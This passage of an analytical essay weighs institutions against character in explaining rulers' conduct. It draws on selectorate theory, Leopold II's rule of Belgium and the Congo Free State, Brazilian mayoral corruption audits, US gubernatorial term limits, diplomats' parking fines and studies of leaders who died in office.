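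In selectorate theory, democracies can still torture because a leader who needs many voters must avoid frightening those voters but can neglect everyone else. Monroe cites preliminary survey evidence that Americans accept torture more readily when the victim has an Arabic name. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a teaching site, Joshua Jackson, Shelby Hall and Daniel Hill found that democracies protect dissidents from police violence much better than other regimes do. They found no such advantage for criminals, and no significant difference between democracies and other countries in police torture of marginalised groups.

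This supports Arena and Nicoletti's complaint about the original model, because safety from the police appears to work partly as a club good.

### How one act of repression leads to the next

Egorov and Sonin (2026) show in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* how a ruler could become steadily more repressive without any change in character. All rulers in their model want the same things and differ only in whether they have ever executed a defeated rival, which everyone remembers.

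After each power struggle, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution removes a rival and may bring a period with no challenger. It also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals, so a future opponent who defeats this ruler will probably execute the ruler to avoid being killed if the ruler returns to power. Once rulers have that reputation, they gain nothing by showing mercy, so they execute every later rival too.

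Losing power now means death, and this affects whom the ruler appoints. The ruler relies on an adviser to report whether the regime is vulnerable. An adviser who sees danger can lie, let the ruler fall and collect a reward R from the opposition. He does so if

R > w + (w + π)(1−q)(1−θ)/(qθ)

where w is his wage for loyalty, π is the punishment if the ruler survives the betrayal, q is the chance that the regime is vulnerable and θ is the chance that he reads the situation correctly. Suppose q is 0.5, w is 1 and π is 3. An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time betrays the ruler only for a reward above 3.7, but one who is right 90 percent of the time will do it for anything above 1.4. The better adviser is cheaper to bribe because he is more certain that the ruler will fall and that nobody will punish him. Frightened rulers therefore prefer less competent advisers. Egorov and Sonin point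 out that Vladimir Putin has given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

The claim that weak advisers lead to disastrous wars is less well supported. Egorov and Sonin write that such advisers eventually make a fatal mistake more likely, but in their equations a ruler with more to lose chooses an adviser who makes defeat in any one power struggle less likely, at the expense of more false alarms and unnecessary precautions. The model can explain the invasion of Ukraine only if we also assume that people who misjudge threats at home misjudge foreign armies too. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the model.

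The account of repression does not depend on that step, and it complicates the timing test for whether power corrupts. A ruler in this model would also get worse over time and be slow to recover, because a reputation for killing rivals lasts for life. Melnick and colleagues likewise found that freedoms shrink the longer a leader stays in office, and attributed this to incentives. A credible offer of safe exile might help separate the explanations. It should make a frightened ruler less repressive fairly soon, but would do much less to change one whom power had made callous.

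The same rules can also produce a peaceful pattern in the model. Rulers who expect mercy if they lose may spare the rivals they defeat, who then survive to compete again. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the 19th century, 17 held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. Peace is easier to sustain when executed or persecuted losers fare worse, because a reputation for repression is then more dangerous to acquire. It is harder to sustain when repression works well.

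There is always an equilibrium in which every winner represses, and under some conditions there is also a peaceful one. When both are possible, incentives alone do not determine which one a country gets. A ruler's scruples could then matter a great deal, because the first execution may commit both that ruler and the next to many more.

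## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Comparisons across countries involve different rulers, so differences in character could be mistaken for effects of institutions. The case of Leopold II largely avoids this problem because he ruled two countries at once. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 until he died in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment", because the same man, with the same upbringing and personality, governed under two sets of rules.

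Bueno de Mesquita derives four hypotheses from selectorate theory:

- Leopold would choose a small winning coalition for the Congo.
- The independent Congo, which began in 1960 with an elected government, would return to a small coalition within a few years, because its leaders could live on copper and foreign aid without taxing labour more heavily.
- Leopold would support good public policies in Belgium, where he inherited a fairly large coalition and had no opportunity to shrink it.
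- Leopold and Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo (which he renamed Zaire) from 1965 to 1997, would both loot the country and neglect its people, because both relied on small coalitions.

The outcomes were already known in 2007, so a match with the record is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### The Belgian record

Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with a long list of reforms. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 the king backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that barred children under 12 from industrial work and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Even Barbara Emerson, a biographer generally hostile to Leopold, thought he wanted to relieve poverty "in a spirit of benevolent paternalism".

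The list gives Leopold too much credit. It includes compulsory primary education, which Belgium introduced in May 1914, more than four years after his death, according to the historian Florence Loriaux's *Le travail des enfants en Belgique* (2026). The 1889 law covered factories, mines, quarries, building sites and other workplaces considered dangerous. It pushed the youngest children into farms, family businesses, cafés and work at home, which it did not cover. In 1896 children under 16 still made up 11.3 percent of industrial workers.

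Bueno de Mesquita also claims that Leopold's reign strengthened Belgium's growth, using fuel consumption from 1830 to 1991 as a measure of economic activity. In the published equation, however, the logarithm of consumption rises by 0.04 a year outside Leopold's reign and by about 0.02 a year during it, which suggests that growth was about half as fast while he was king. The estimated effect of his reign on the level of consumption in year *t* is 50.29 − 0.02*t*. The significance test adds 50.29 and −0.02, so it tests the effect for the year AD 1 rather than for the years of his reign.

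### Rubber quotas and mass death in the Congo

In the Congo, Leopold had no parliament or voters to satisfy. In the early 1890s his government claimed most of the rubber forests as state property and leased large areas to private companies. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero 2021) reports that he was the majority shareholder in the two largest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise.

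The companies collected rubber as a tax. A European agent counted the men in the villages around his post and required each to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one district, meeting this quota took men about ten days out of every 14. The agents earned more when production rose. Armed sentries, usually recruited from other regions, enforced the quotas. They flogged or killed men who fell short and held their families hostage. In July 1902, agents at a single post imprisoned 44 village chiefs.

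The Free State used its army, the Force Publique, against villagers who resisted. Its men earned low salaries and depended heavily on commissions, according to Bueno de Mesquita. Officers demanded a human hand for every bullet as proof that soldiers had not wasted ammunition, and soldiers cut hands from women and children to make up the number. One soldier told a Danish missionary that an official had promised the men shorter service if they brought in plenty of hands.

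Leopold's government did pass rules against abuse, including a 1903 limit on forced labour of 40 hours a month, but the limit had little practical effect. The historian Aldwin Roes (2010) recounts in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* that the government set this limit while also telling its officials that revenue should keep rising.

Nobody knows how many people died. Published estimates run from about 3 million to more than 20 million. Lowes and Montero use the well-known figure of 10 million, or about half the population, but it covers 1880 to 1920, a longer period than Leopold's rule. Roes reports that some historians accept a loss of about half, while others think the data are too poor to support any total. Sleeping sickness, smallpox and famine killed many of the victims, though forced labour and raids made people much more vulnerable to them. Bueno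 de Mesquita's popular account, *Dateline Congo* (The Globalist, 2010), is therefore misleading when it suggests that the Force Publique may have murdered ten million people. Historians still dispute whether the deaths amount to genocide, according to *The Crime of the Congo* (2023).

### Were the Belgian reforms Leopold's?

The contrast between the two countries is real, but it is less clear that Leopold's own choices explain the reforms in Belgium. Although he had considerable power there and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, he could not pass laws without parliament, and other people had strong reasons to want these reforms.

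Belgians had argued about child labour for half a century before 1889. In March 1886 workers revolted for 11 days, and The Brussels Times' *Today in History* describes soldiers firing on strikers. The government set up a commission of inquiry that year. Its proposals formed the basis of the child labour bill, according to the ministers' explanation in La Chambre's *Réglementation du travail des femmes et des enfants*. Belga News Agency's *Compulsory education ended child labour in Belgium* also gives some credit to the Belgian Workers' Party, founded in 1885. The king may well have approved of the law, but it could probably have passed under a less sympathetic king.

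Bueno de Mesquita also says that Leopold helped promote universal male suffrage. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reports that in April 1893 both houses of parliament rejected every plan to widen the vote, and the labour party called a strike that led to riots and deaths. Parliament then gave all men over 25 a vote, but diluted the workers' influence by giving some men extra votes. The reform would count against selectorate theory if Leopold had chosen it freely, but a concession made under threat of revolt would fit the theory.

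The small electorate before 1893 is a bigger problem for the claim that Belgium had a large coalition. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figure, 137,000 people could vote out of nearly six million, or about 2.3 percent. A majority of those voters would be little more than 1 percent of the population. He cites Belgium's high Polity score as evidence of a large coalition, but Polity doesn't measure how many people can vote.

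A defender of the theory could reply that about 70,000 supporters are still far too many to bribe one by one, and that the Congo's coalition was perhaps a few hundred times smaller. This is a good reason to expect railways and sound money in Belgium, but it explains the child labour law poorly. Only men who paid enough tax could vote, and many of the families the law protected had no vote. Factory owners, who could vote, bore much of the cost. Fear of another revolt seems a better explanation than the size of the electorate.

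Leopold did not need to win elections to remain king, because he had inherited the throne. Voters could change his ministers and frustrate his plans, but they could not easily remove him. Selectorate theory is about what rulers do to stay in office, so it applies more naturally to Belgium's prime ministers than to its king.

### What else differed between the two countries?

A good natural experiment would change the rules and little else. Here, several other things changed too.

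| | Belgium | Congo Free State |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | Leopold inherited a constitution | Leopold chose most of the rules himself |
| Opposition nearby | Ministers, parliament, newspapers and strikers | African resistance, which his forces fought with great violence |
| Revenue | An industrial economy | Ivory at first, then rubber collected by force |
| Distance | He lived there | He never visited |
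| Race | He ruled fellow Europeans | Europeans ruled Africans, whom they regarded as inferior |

The first difference matters most for questions about character. Leopold's ambitions came before the Congo's institutions and helped to create them, so the institutions cannot be treated as an independent cause of what he did there. Jan Vandersmissen (2011) shows in *The king's most eloquent campaigner* that Leopold had wanted a colony since the early 1860s, before he became king, and had toured Egypt, India and China to study how colonies worked. Most Belgian politicians thought colonies were expensive and might endanger the country's neutrality, so Leopold pursued his own, with help from geographers, lawyers and economists.

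Revenue best explains when the violence grew. Leopold was as unconstrained in 1885 as in 1895, but the rubber system began only in 1893, after the pneumatic tyre had raised demand for rubber and the state had nearly run out of money. Roes finds that until about 1890 the Free State mostly infiltrated African trade networks, though it was already plundering and forcing people to work. If the size of Leopold's coalition stayed the same, it cannot explain the change.

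Rubber also fits poorly with the theory's account of natural resources. Oil or aid lets a ruler do without a productive population, but Leopold needed almost every adult man to work and used violence to force them. Mobutu's copper and aid fit the theory better, so the two rulers may have become predatory for different reasons.

Roes traces the violence in the Congo partly to a state too poor and thinly staffed to control its own agents, who often improvised. The agents faced constant pressure to increase production, earned bonuses for doing so and ran little risk of punishment. They also copied methods from the slave trade in the east. Roes thinks neither the king's "rotten personality" nor the Congo's legal system is enough to explain the violence. The explanation is largely institutional, but it depends more on how Leopold paid and supervised his subordinates than on how many supporters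 he needed.

### Mobutu and the role of racism

Bueno de Mesquita uses the case of Mobutu, who was Congolese, to separate the effects of institutions from those of racism. Mobutu took power in 1965, soon ended competitive elections, and stole much of the country's foreign aid. Zaire's people were poorer than the African average and suffered more torture. Racism is therefore not necessary for a government in the Congo to be predatory.

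Racism may still have had an effect under Leopold, even if similar outcomes can occur without it. Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu, although Mobutu ruled for longer. If their coalitions were about equally small, something else must explain much of the difference. Possible explanations include racism and the labour needed for rubber.

Roes describes how racism made the violence worse. Officials justified forced labour by claiming that Africans were lazy, courts gave light penalties for crimes against them, and contempt made it easier to torture and kill. Coalition membership cannot explain all of this, because most Belgians were outside the electorate too. Belgian soldiers shot strikers in 1886, but the government did not hold workers' families hostage over missed quotas. Race may explain part of that difference, though Belgian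 workers could also disrupt the economy much closer to the capital.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that racism is not a sufficient explanation either, because racist governments ruled most of Africa and few were as murderous as Leopold's. He thinks other colonists' home governments restrained them at least modestly. That is plausible, but Roes notes that others copied Leopold's rubber system elsewhere, including in the French Congo. France was a republic with a broad electorate, but Africans in the French Congo had no say in choosing its government.

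The second hypothesis has a similar problem. Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first elected prime minister, took office in June 1960 and was murdered in January 1961. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the evidence points to American and Belgian complicity. If he is right, foreign governments helped end the Congo's brief democracy, so its collapse is not good evidence of how Congolese leaders would have changed the rules if left alone.

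The Congo can also be compared before and after 1908, when Belgium took it over and the Belgian parliament gained control. Bueno de Mesquita calls the new rulers a significant improvement. Roes agrees that they made important legal reforms and gradually reduced the worst physical abuse, but he finds little evidence that 1908 was a turning point in practice. Forced rubber collection had already ended in some areas, partly because the vines were exhausted, while in Kasai and Lomami it continued after the takeover. Because both the ruler and the institutions changed, even a sudden improvement would not have shown which change caused it.

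### What the concession system did

Lowes and Montero make a cleaner comparison, between villages just inside and just outside the Abir and Anversoise concessions. Leopold ruled both groups, which were equally far from Brussels and faced the same racism. Europeans had barely mapped the interior in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. At the borders, Lowes and Montero found no clear differences in rainfall, elevation, earlier population density or exposure to the Atlantic slave trade.

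Using household surveys from 2007 and 2014, they estimated how each outcome changed with distance from the border on either side, then measured the gap between the two trend lines at the border. Among people within 100 kilometres of the border, they estimate that those inside the former concessions have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, compared with an average of 5.1. Their household wealth is about 26 percent lower, and their children are about nine percentile points lower in height for their age. These are large effects for a system that lasted only 14 years and ended a century before the surveys.

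River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the test at the edges of the country's other major basins. Most of the effects there were smaller or less harmful. They also found no sign that missionaries or later colonial governments had favoured one side. Healthier or more educated people may have moved out of the concessions, but only very heavy migration could explain the whole gap.

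Part of the damage may have come through village chiefs. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the border of the Anversoise concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People whose families came from these villages were also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another when their chiefs failed them.

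I find this comparison the most convincing evidence in the case that institutions mattered, because Leopold's character cannot explain a difference between two groups of villages that he ruled at the same time. But it does not isolate the effect of coalition size, since his coalition was the same for both. The concessions combined quotas, armed sentries and compliant chiefs, and the comparison measures their joint effect. It also understates the harm done by the Free State as a whole, because people outside the concessions suffered too. And it cannot show whether another owner would have granted such concessions.

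### Which was the real Leopold?

Bueno de Mesquita asks whether the real Leopold was the reforming king of Belgium or the murderous owner of the Congo, and concludes that the owner "comes closest to the mark". Belgium's institutions constrained Leopold, while in the Congo he could do as he liked. Bueno de Mesquita calls him a bad person who governed Belgium well because the rules there encouraged it.

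This is close to the revelation claim that weak constraints expose what a ruler was already like. Bueno de Mesquita could still hold that almost anyone would have behaved as Leopold did in the Congo. But he also names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats, so he accepts that rulers with small coalitions can behave very differently.

Leopold's spending also suggests that he wanted more than wealth. Roes thinks Leopold was pursuing a political project, and points to his costly expeditions towards the Nile and the grand imperial architecture he encouraged in Belgium. Selectorate theory can explain why Leopold had so much to spend, but not why he spent it on an empire.

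Chiang Kai-shek, also on Bueno de Mesquita's list, ruled two polities, China for 20 years and Taiwan for 25. Taiwan prospered under him far more than China had, although he kept power in a small group and ruled by martial law. In China he had fought Japan, the Communists and regional warlords, whereas in Taiwan he had American aid and protection. His party also had few ties to Taiwanese landlords, so it could redistribute their land without losing many of its own supporters. He also ruled the two places one after the other, so losing China may be part of why he governed Taiwan differently.

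## Officials whose accountability changed: mayors, governors, diplomats and laboratory leaders

Leopold and Chiang each governed under two sets of rules, but two rulers are too few to show how most people would respond to such a change. There are many more mayors, governors and diplomats, and the laws that determine what they can get away with sometimes change for reasons that have little to do with any one of them. Elections complicate the comparison, however, because they also change who holds office.

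### Sanctioning officials and selecting good ones

Fearon (1999), *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, defines an official as accountable to voters if the official is understood to have a duty to act on their behalf and they can reward or punish the official's performance. Madison hoped elections would both select good officials and sanction bad ones, but Fearon argued that selection tends to crowd out sanctioning.

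Suppose all politicians are equally greedy. Voters could announce that they will re-elect a mayor only if he or she steals less than a certain amount. The threat is believable because any replacement would be just as greedy, so voters lose nothing by keeping their word.

Suppose that some politicians are honest and that a mayor's record gives voters a slight clue about whether the mayor is one of them. Voting cannot undo past theft and only decides who governs next. If the record suggests a 51 percent chance that the mayor is honest, and an unknown challenger has a 50 percent chance, a voter who cares about the future prefers the mayor, even if the mayor missed the announced standard. One percentage point is enough because the candidates are otherwise equal to the voter. Fearon concluded that any such variation among politicians makes it rational to vote entirely on type. Sanctioning then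 occurs only as a by-product, when bad politicians behave well to pass as good ones.

This conclusion depends on voters looking only to the future. Voters who want to punish a thief for its own sake can still carry out a threat, and many real voters probably do.

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, model the same problem over two terms, adapting a model by Timothy Besley. A share π of candidates is honest. In his first term, a corrupt mayor has the chance to steal a random amount r. If he steals it, voters notice and replace him. If he doesn't, he wins a second term, in which he can steal without fear of the voters. That second term is worth δ(μ + E) to him, where μ is the average amount he could steal, E is his enjoyment of office and δ is the weight he gives to the future. He therefore behaves honestly in his first term if r is no larger than δ(μ + E),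 which happens with probability λ.

When voters see a clean first term, the chance that the mayor is honest is

π/[π + (1−π)λ]

The probability that a mayor with a clean record is honest is at least π, the probability that an unknown challenger is honest, so voters re-elect clean mayors and dismiss the rest. The table shows what happens if half of all candidates are honest.

| Chance that a corrupt mayor behaves in the first term (λ) | Mayors who steal in their first term | Re-elected mayors who steal in their second |
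|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

The better elections are at deterring corrupt mayors from stealing (sanctioning), the worse they are at removing them from office (selection). If the prospect of re-election stops every corrupt mayor from stealing in the first term, voters can't tell which mayors are corrupt, and half of second-term mayors steal. If it stops none of them, voters can identify all the corrupt mayors and vote them out, so no second-term mayor steals.

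In the middle row, 50 percent of mayors would steal without elections, so incentives reduce first-term theft by 30 percentage points. But the gap between first-term and second-term mayors is only 17.5 points, because voters have already removed some of the thieves before the second term. Comparing the two groups in real data can therefore understate the effect of incentives.

The main position between the institutional and psychological camps is that elections, though an institution, work partly by selecting officials for their character. They also deter corruption, and that effect would disappear sooner if a country abolished elections. Corrupt officials could start stealing at once, while honest ones would keep governing honestly until someone replaced them.

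### Brazilian mayors who could not run again

Brazil allowed mayors to seek a second consecutive term from the 2000 election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery, and it invited the press and political parties to watch the draw. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each place checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints. In Itapetinga, they found that the municipality had posted calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had applied in time.

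Ferraz and Finan used these reports to estimate the share of audited federal money lost to fraud, diversion and inflated prices in 476 municipalities. The 270 first-term mayors could run again in 2004, while the 206 second-term mayors could not. Corruption accounted for 5.5 percent of the money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors.

Although the audited municipalities were chosen by lottery, voters had determined which mayors were in their second term. Ferraz and Finan therefore made several comparisons, each meant to rule out a different explanation.

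| Comparison with second-term mayors | Other explanation it addresses | How much less first-term mayors stole (percentage points of audited money) |
|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, no adjustments | | 1.9 |
| All first-term mayors, adjusted for mayor, municipality, state and audit round | Measured differences between places | 2.7 |
| Adjusted for how narrowly the incumbent won or lost in 2000 | Unmeasured differences between places | 2.8 to 4.7 |
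| First-term mayors who won re-election in 2004 | Political ability | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who seemed likely to win, judging by unaudited places | Political ability | 3.4 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator before | Experience | 2.7 |

The close-election comparison works because towns where the incumbent barely won should resemble towns where the incumbent barely lost, so whether a town gets a second-term mayor or a newcomer is more or less luck. But second-term mayors still differ from newcomers in experience and perhaps in ability.

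Ability could matter if politicians who are good at winning elections are also good at stealing. Comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election helps account for ability, but the audits could affect who won. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared places audited before the 2004 election with places audited after it, and found that publishing the results significantly affected the re-election of corrupt mayors. The winners in towns audited before the election were therefore probably cleaner than winners elsewhere. For this reason, the 2011 paper also includes a prediction of who would have won without the audits.

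The explanation closest to Acton's is that mayors learn to be corrupt as they gain experience in power. The comparison with former mayors is evidence against this, although the comparison that includes former legislators is not statistically significant. Two other results are stronger evidence against it. First-term mayors committed about as many violations that voters rarely notice, such as storing medicine badly, as second-term mayors did. First-term mayors were also about 6 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to win a federal grant for visible public works in their first year, but about 8 points more likely by the election year. (The paper gives the later figure as 14, but that is the change since the first year.) A general decline in a mayor's character would not explain why second-term mayors were worse mainly at the things voters could see.

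Still, none of these comparisons tracks the same mayor from one term to the next, so they cannot show how many second-term mayors, if any, became more corrupt in office.

Ferraz and Finan's headline estimate, which makes no adjustments, is that mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less than those who could not. With all the adjustments, the gap is 2.7 percentage points out of 7.4, or about 36 percent. Their earlier draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (2007), reported that mayors who could not run again stole 57 percent more, which means the others stole 36 percent less. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the theft therefore seems to depend on the prospect of re-election.

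Whether a mayor could run again explains only about 1 percent of the variation in corruption between municipalities, and all the measured factors together explain 20 percent. The auditors found no corruption in about a fifth of the municipalities, including some whose mayors could not run again. The remaining variation includes differences in local opportunities to steal and luck in what the auditors found, so it can't all be attributed to character. But it is large enough that mayors with the same incentives could still have behaved differently.

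Lame ducks could still be prosecuted, and a few hoped to return after sitting out a term, as 12 percent of them did in 2008. If they had faced no consequences, they might have stolen much more.

**Where voters had better information.** In municipalities with no local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors stole almost 10 percentage points more than first-term mayors. Where there was one, the gap was only 1.4 points. Second-term mayors were cleaner in places with local media, but first-term mayors were more corrupt there. (The paper's conclusion states this result the wrong way round.)

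Ferraz and Finan explain this as selection. Corrupt mayors who expect journalists to expose them gain nothing by pretending to be honest, so they steal in their first term and lose the election. The mayors who survive to a second term are then more honest on average. This fits Fearon's logic, but the paper also describes a version of the model in which journalists expose what mayors do rather than what they are like. In that version, local media should widen the gap between first-term and second-term mayors, so the theory could have explained either result. Towns with a newspaper may also differ from towns without one in many other ways.

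### American governors with one term or two

Brazil's rules were the same everywhere, so every mayor who could not run again had already won re-election. The American states allow a different comparison. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states that had limited governors to a single term began to allow two. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, use this change to separate sanctioning from selection. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce, who helped develop selectorate theory.)

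They use governors in single-term states as the baseline, because these governors cannot run for re-election and have not been re-elected. First-term governors under a two-term limit have not been re-elected either, but they can run again, so if they do better than the baseline, the reason should be accountability. Second-term governors under a two-term limit cannot run again, but voters have already re-elected them, so if they do better than the baseline, the reason should be competence.

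The study covers 1950 to 2000 and treats low taxes, low spending, low borrowing costs and fast growth as signs of good performance. The regressions adjust for national changes from year to year, lasting differences between states, each state's own trend, and the parties in power, among other things. The table compares the two kinds of governor with governors limited to a single term.

| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again (accountability) | Second-term governors who could not (competence) |
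|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher (not significant) |

The growth difference due to accountability is large, about a quarter of average growth. Accountability and selection have effects of about the same size on every outcome, so Alt and colleagues conclude that elections improved government about as much by choosing better governors as by giving governors a reason to try.

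This would explain why the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more, but that the difference faded when they added data from later decades. The difference could fade even if governors still responded to incentives in the same way. In the early years, most lame ducks were serving their only term. Later, more of them had already won re-election, so their greater competence offset their weaker incentives. Someone who saw only the later data might have concluded that incentives do not matter.

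The equal effects could also reflect other improvements in the states at about the time of the reform. In these 14 states, single-term governors served before the reform, and nearly all the governors in the other two groups served after it, so any such improvement would make both groups look better than the earlier governors by about the same amount. Under the two-term limit, first-term and second-term governors performed almost the same. This could be because the accountability and competence effects were equal and cancelled out, or because neither effect existed and the states had become better run.

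Alt and colleagues try to address this problem in several ways. The states changed their rules in different years, so a single national improvement cannot explain the results. Leaving out the governors who were in office during the change makes most of the estimates larger. They also consider whether the chance of a second term attracted better candidates, which they say would exaggerate the competence effect. It would exaggerate the accountability effect too, because those better candidates would also serve first terms. After the reforms, governors' previous political experience rose by slightly less than two years. The increase was not statistically significant, but experience is a rough measure of quality.

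Voters may have removed weak governors, or those who stayed may have learned on the job, and the study's measure of "competence" also does not separate the two. In either case, competence is not quite what psychological accounts mean by character. A governor who manages the budget well might be vain or dishonest, and one who cuts spending might do it by neglecting schools. The Brazilian study is more informative about character because it measures theft, but the American one is better evidence that elections can work by keeping a certain kind of person in office.

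Following the same official into a final term would isolate the effect of incentives better, but it works poorly for officials limited to two terms, because they gain experience at the same time as they lose the chance to run again. Some American state legislatures allow more terms, so researchers can compare a legislator's last term with several earlier ones.

### Diplomats who did not have to pay for parking

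Mayors and governors work under the rules of their own country, so their norms and incentives are hard to separate. United Nations diplomats in New York come from all over the world and park on the same streets. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected them from paying parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used their unpaid tickets to measure how officials from different countries behave when the city cannot punish them.

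Diplomats from countries that score badly in surveys of corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel report that unpaid violations dropped sharply after the authorities gained the right in 2002 to confiscate offenders' diplomatic licence plates.

Before 2002, diplomats facing the same loose rules behaved differently, which is hard to explain by incentives alone. When the rules tightened in 2002, their conduct changed quickly even though their upbringing could not have, so conduct probably doesn't depend mainly on character. The revelation claim fits both results best.

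In *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and Miguel also found that the differences between countries persisted over time, and that officials from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably committed significantly more violations. A diplomat may therefore have ignored a ticket out of contempt for the host country rather than a general willingness to abuse office.

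Fisman and Miguel argue that only cultural norms constrained diplomats who had immunity, which seems too strong. A foreign ministry can discipline a diplomat who embarrasses it, and ministries in honest governments are probably more likely to do so. Some of the difference in parking violations between countries could therefore reflect incentives at home. Selection could matter too, if corrupt governments give comfortable posts in New York to relatives and cronies, who might park illegally whatever country they came from. Neither explanation requires ordinary people in corrupt countries to have different norms.

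Even if norms explain the pattern, they are shared by a national group and so differ from individual character. The comparison shows that officials bring habits from one institutional setting into another, and that those habits can affect their conduct for years when nothing opposes them. Illegal parking is also a minor offence. A diplomat who would never take a bribe might still leave a car in front of a hydrant, so the effect of enforcement may differ in size for theft or violence.

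### Leaders in the laboratory

The political scientist Andrew Bausch (2014) tested selectorate theory in a laboratory by assigning coalition sizes to his subjects. Unlike Leopold in the Congo, his subjects did not choose how many supporters they needed. If their conduct changes with the assigned number, their character cannot have caused both the number and the conduct.

A simple game shows what the theory predicts. Suppose five people have $10 each and elect one of themselves to decide who must put their money into a common fund. The fund grows by half and everyone gets an equal share. If all five contribute, each ends up with $15. But the leader could exempt himself and his supporters and make only the others pay.

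| Supporters the leader needs, including himself | Each supporter gets if only outsiders pay | Each outsider gets | Everyone gets if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $19 | $9 | $15 |
| 3 | $16 | $6 | $15 |
| 4 | $13 | $3 | $15 |

A leader who needs two or three supporters can make them better off by exploiting the others. With four, only one person is left to exploit, and the coalition does better if everybody contributes. Greed is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the number of supporters the leader needs, as selectorate theory argues. Character could matter more easily when the leader needs three supporters, because treating everyone fairly costs each supporter $1, compared with $4 when the leader needs two.

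*An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, by Hamman, Weber and Woon, reports a related experiment in which groups elected a leader to make decisions about a public good. Leaders had reasons to hold back their own contributions, or to favour a bare majority at everyone else's expense, but the groups still achieved full provision. Hamman and colleagues attribute this mainly to selection, because groups elected leaders who were inclined to help everyone and replaced those who did not make everyone contribute in full.

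In some groups, as the table would suggest, the smallest possible winning coalition lived off the contributions of the rest. The same electoral rules therefore produced both generous government and exploitation. A theory that assumes that all leaders are equally selfish can explain the exploitation more easily than the generosity.

The experiment probably makes selection look easier than it is in politics. Members of a small group can see whether a leader made everyone contribute, whereas Brazilian voters needed federal auditors to find out where school lunch money had gone. Voters in Fearon's model can act on even a slight clue about a politician's type, but the clue has to be real, and corrupt politicians have good reason to mislead them. The experiment's stakes were also tiny. A generous leader gave up a few dollars, while a politician may have to give up a fortune or a chance of staying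 out of prison.

Selection also need not favour leaders who are good for everybody. Voters in a large electorate gain from choosing an honest leader because they share in the public goods that honesty protects. A few generals choosing a president may prefer someone who will let them steal and can frighten their rivals, so they might choose a brutal leader even if they judge character as carefully as voters do. A small winning coalition would then make government worse in two ways, by rewarding bad conduct and by promoting people inclined to it. A new ruler chosen by the same generals would probably govern much like the old one.

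## What happens when the ruler changes and the institutions do not

If the same generals would choose the same kind of ruler again, replacing one dictator with another should make little difference. This is hard to test because rulers usually lose office under conditions that can also affect what happens next. A recession, for example, can bring down a government, but economies tend to recover from recessions anyway, so a new leader may get credit for growth that would have returned under the old one. Economists have therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. A heart attack is about as likely in a boom as in a slump, so the timing of the change in leader has little to do with the state of the economy.

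### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died of natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of those deaths had usable growth data from before and after. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, because the unrest that leads to a killing may also hurt the economy. Earlier growth did not predict when the leaders died.

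For each death they compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, omitting the year of the death. The two averages would differ somewhat by luck even if leaders made no difference. If a country's yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, luck alone gives the change a variance of 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by this amount and averaged the results to get a number J, which should be about 1 if leaders do not matter. If they do, and if successive leaders are unrelated in quality, then

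J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

where θ is the effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average. They found a J of 1.312, with σ at 6 percentage points. Solving for θ gives 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is a very large effect for one person.

The evidence that J exceeds 1 is only moderately strong (p = 0.057). A second test, which ranks each change against changes at other times in the same country, gives stronger evidence (p = 0.017). When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

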